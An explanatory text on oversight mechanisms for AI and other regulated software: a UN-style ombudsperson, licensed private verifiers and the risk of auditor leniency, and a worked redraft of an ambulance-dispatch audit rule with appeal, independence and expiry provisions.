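An appeal can go to an independent body other than a court. The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State, and all countries must freeze the assets of those listed and stop them from travelling. For years, people on the list had no independent body to turn to. The EU's highest court objected to this in 2008, and in 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal.

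1. A listed person sends a request. A lawyer can help but isn't required.
2. The Ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence.
3. The Ombudsperson questions the person or their lawyer and puts the evidence to them as far as secrecy allows.
4. The Ombudsperson sends a report and a recommendation to the Council's sanctions committee, on which all 15 Council members sit.
5. If the recommendation is removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days, unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council.

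The last step gives the office most of its power. A single government can't quietly block a removal in the committee, because the recommendation takes effect if the committee does nothing.

*Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that the committee had decided 102 cases by September 2024 and granted 71 of the requests, or 70%. People with strong cases are more likely to apply, so we can't infer that 70% of the names on the list were wrong. But the decisions do show that governments will accept an independent reviewer even on terrorism. The Ombudsperson's office had also made 22 standing arrangements to see classified information, which weakens the claim that secret evidence makes an appeal impossible.

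The office covers only this one list and can't overrule the Council. It received no new requests in the six months before the report, and Malanjum thought many listed people might not know it existed. In the two cases completed during that period, seven governments did not reply to the office. Even so, the committee took another name off the list in June 2025 after considering the Ombudsperson's report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

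An Ombudsperson for AI, with a security clearance to read classified tests, could review decisions to hold back a model. The Ombudsperson's recommendation would stand unless a named official overruled it in writing. Reviews would have to be much faster than the UN Ombudsperson's, which take months. The government kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks, so its developer would have needed an answer within days.

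### Licensed private verifiers

Governments may lack the staff to check AI systems themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). Under their plan, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and can revoke their licences.

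Under this arrangement, elected representatives would set the acceptable level of risk, an important decision that belongs with them but that California's SB 53 leaves to each developer. Private regulators could also pay the salaries that AI experts expect, and a new method would not need a new statute.

But the plan depends on outcomes that a government can measure, and a government can't learn much from the absence of a rare disaster. Suppose it wants each developer to have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, but one private regulator is so lax that its five clients each have a 1 in 100 chance. There is about a 60% chance that none of them will have a catastrophe in ten years. The lax regulator would probably look as good as a careful one, and it would be cheaper.

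The regulators also need clients, so they have a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with 473 industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants cut their pollution.

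An AI audit is harder to recheck than a pollution reading from a chimney, but a government could still assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and repeat a sample of their tests. It should do all this before relying on competition among auditors. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a voluntary version of licensed verification that would give certified companies some protection in lawsuits. That would be riskier for the public, because a lenient certificate could weaken an accident victim's claim.

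### Redrafting an auditor requirement

Suppose software that sends out ambulances fails in one city and a patient dies. The state's health department wants outside audits quickly, and on 1 February 2027 it adds this clause to its contracts:

"From 1 March 2027, a supplier of ambulance dispatch software shall hold a safety certificate from an auditor approved by the Dispatch Software Association. Audits shall follow the Association's guidelines as revised from time to time."

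The Association gives its guidelines only to members, and its members sell dispatch software. The clause cites no statute and provides no appeal or expiry date, so it shows all five warning signs. The department could keep the same starting date and write this instead:

1. From 1 March 2027, a supplier shall pass a safety audit under the 2026 edition of the Association's guidelines. The department shall publish that edition free of charge.
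2. The department makes this rule under section 8 of the Ambulance Services Act.
3. The department shall assign each supplier an auditor with no financial tie to any seller of dispatch software. Suppliers shall pay a fixed fee into a common fund, from which the department pays the auditors.
4. The auditor shall report to the department. The department shall decide whether the supplier has passed and give written reasons within ten working days.
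5. A supplier, patient group or ambulance worker may appeal to an independent reviewer, who shall decide the matter afresh within 30 days. Until then, a system that failed may stay in use only if a human dispatcher checks every call.
6. This rule expires on 1 September 2028 unless the department has adopted it again after public comment and the legislature has approved the longest delay that the software may add to an emergency call.

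The new clause makes the Association an adviser, a role American courts tend to accept more readily. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) summarises one example, a 6–3 ruling on telephone subsidies. According to the comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, the Supreme Court was satisfied because the agency appointed the private company's board, approved its budget, considered complaints from scratch and alone set the charges. Items 3 to 5 give the health department and the reviewer similar control over the audits.

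Suppose an auditor fails a small supplier because the auditor tested its software with ten times the state's real call volume. The supplier would lose its contracts under the first clause unless the auditor changed its mind, but under the second it could get a new decision within about six weeks of the audit. Or suppose another auditor passes a large supplier's system, but ambulance crews notice that it often misplaces calls from new housing estates. The crews could only complain under the first clause, whereas the second lets them appeal and have the certificate withdrawn.

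The department might also spend $600,000 on these protections over the 18 months: $300,000 on the reviewer, $150,000 on public comments, $90,000 on grants to patient groups and $60,000 on the right to publish the guidelines. If it split that among 30 suppliers, each would pay $20,000 on top of perhaps $60,000 for the audits. A supplier that makes $600,000 a year from the state would lose $900,000 over the same period if an auditor wrongly shut it out, so correcting one such mistake would save that supplier more than all the protections cost.

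The dated edition could miss a new kind of failure, so the department should be able to adopt a later edition on two weeks' notice, with the same right of appeal. The expiry date is the bigger risk. If the department publishes its formal proposal in April 2027 and finishes by December, legislators will have eight months to vote on the permitted delay. If they don't vote in time, the audits will end, and ambulance services will have to check the software themselves.
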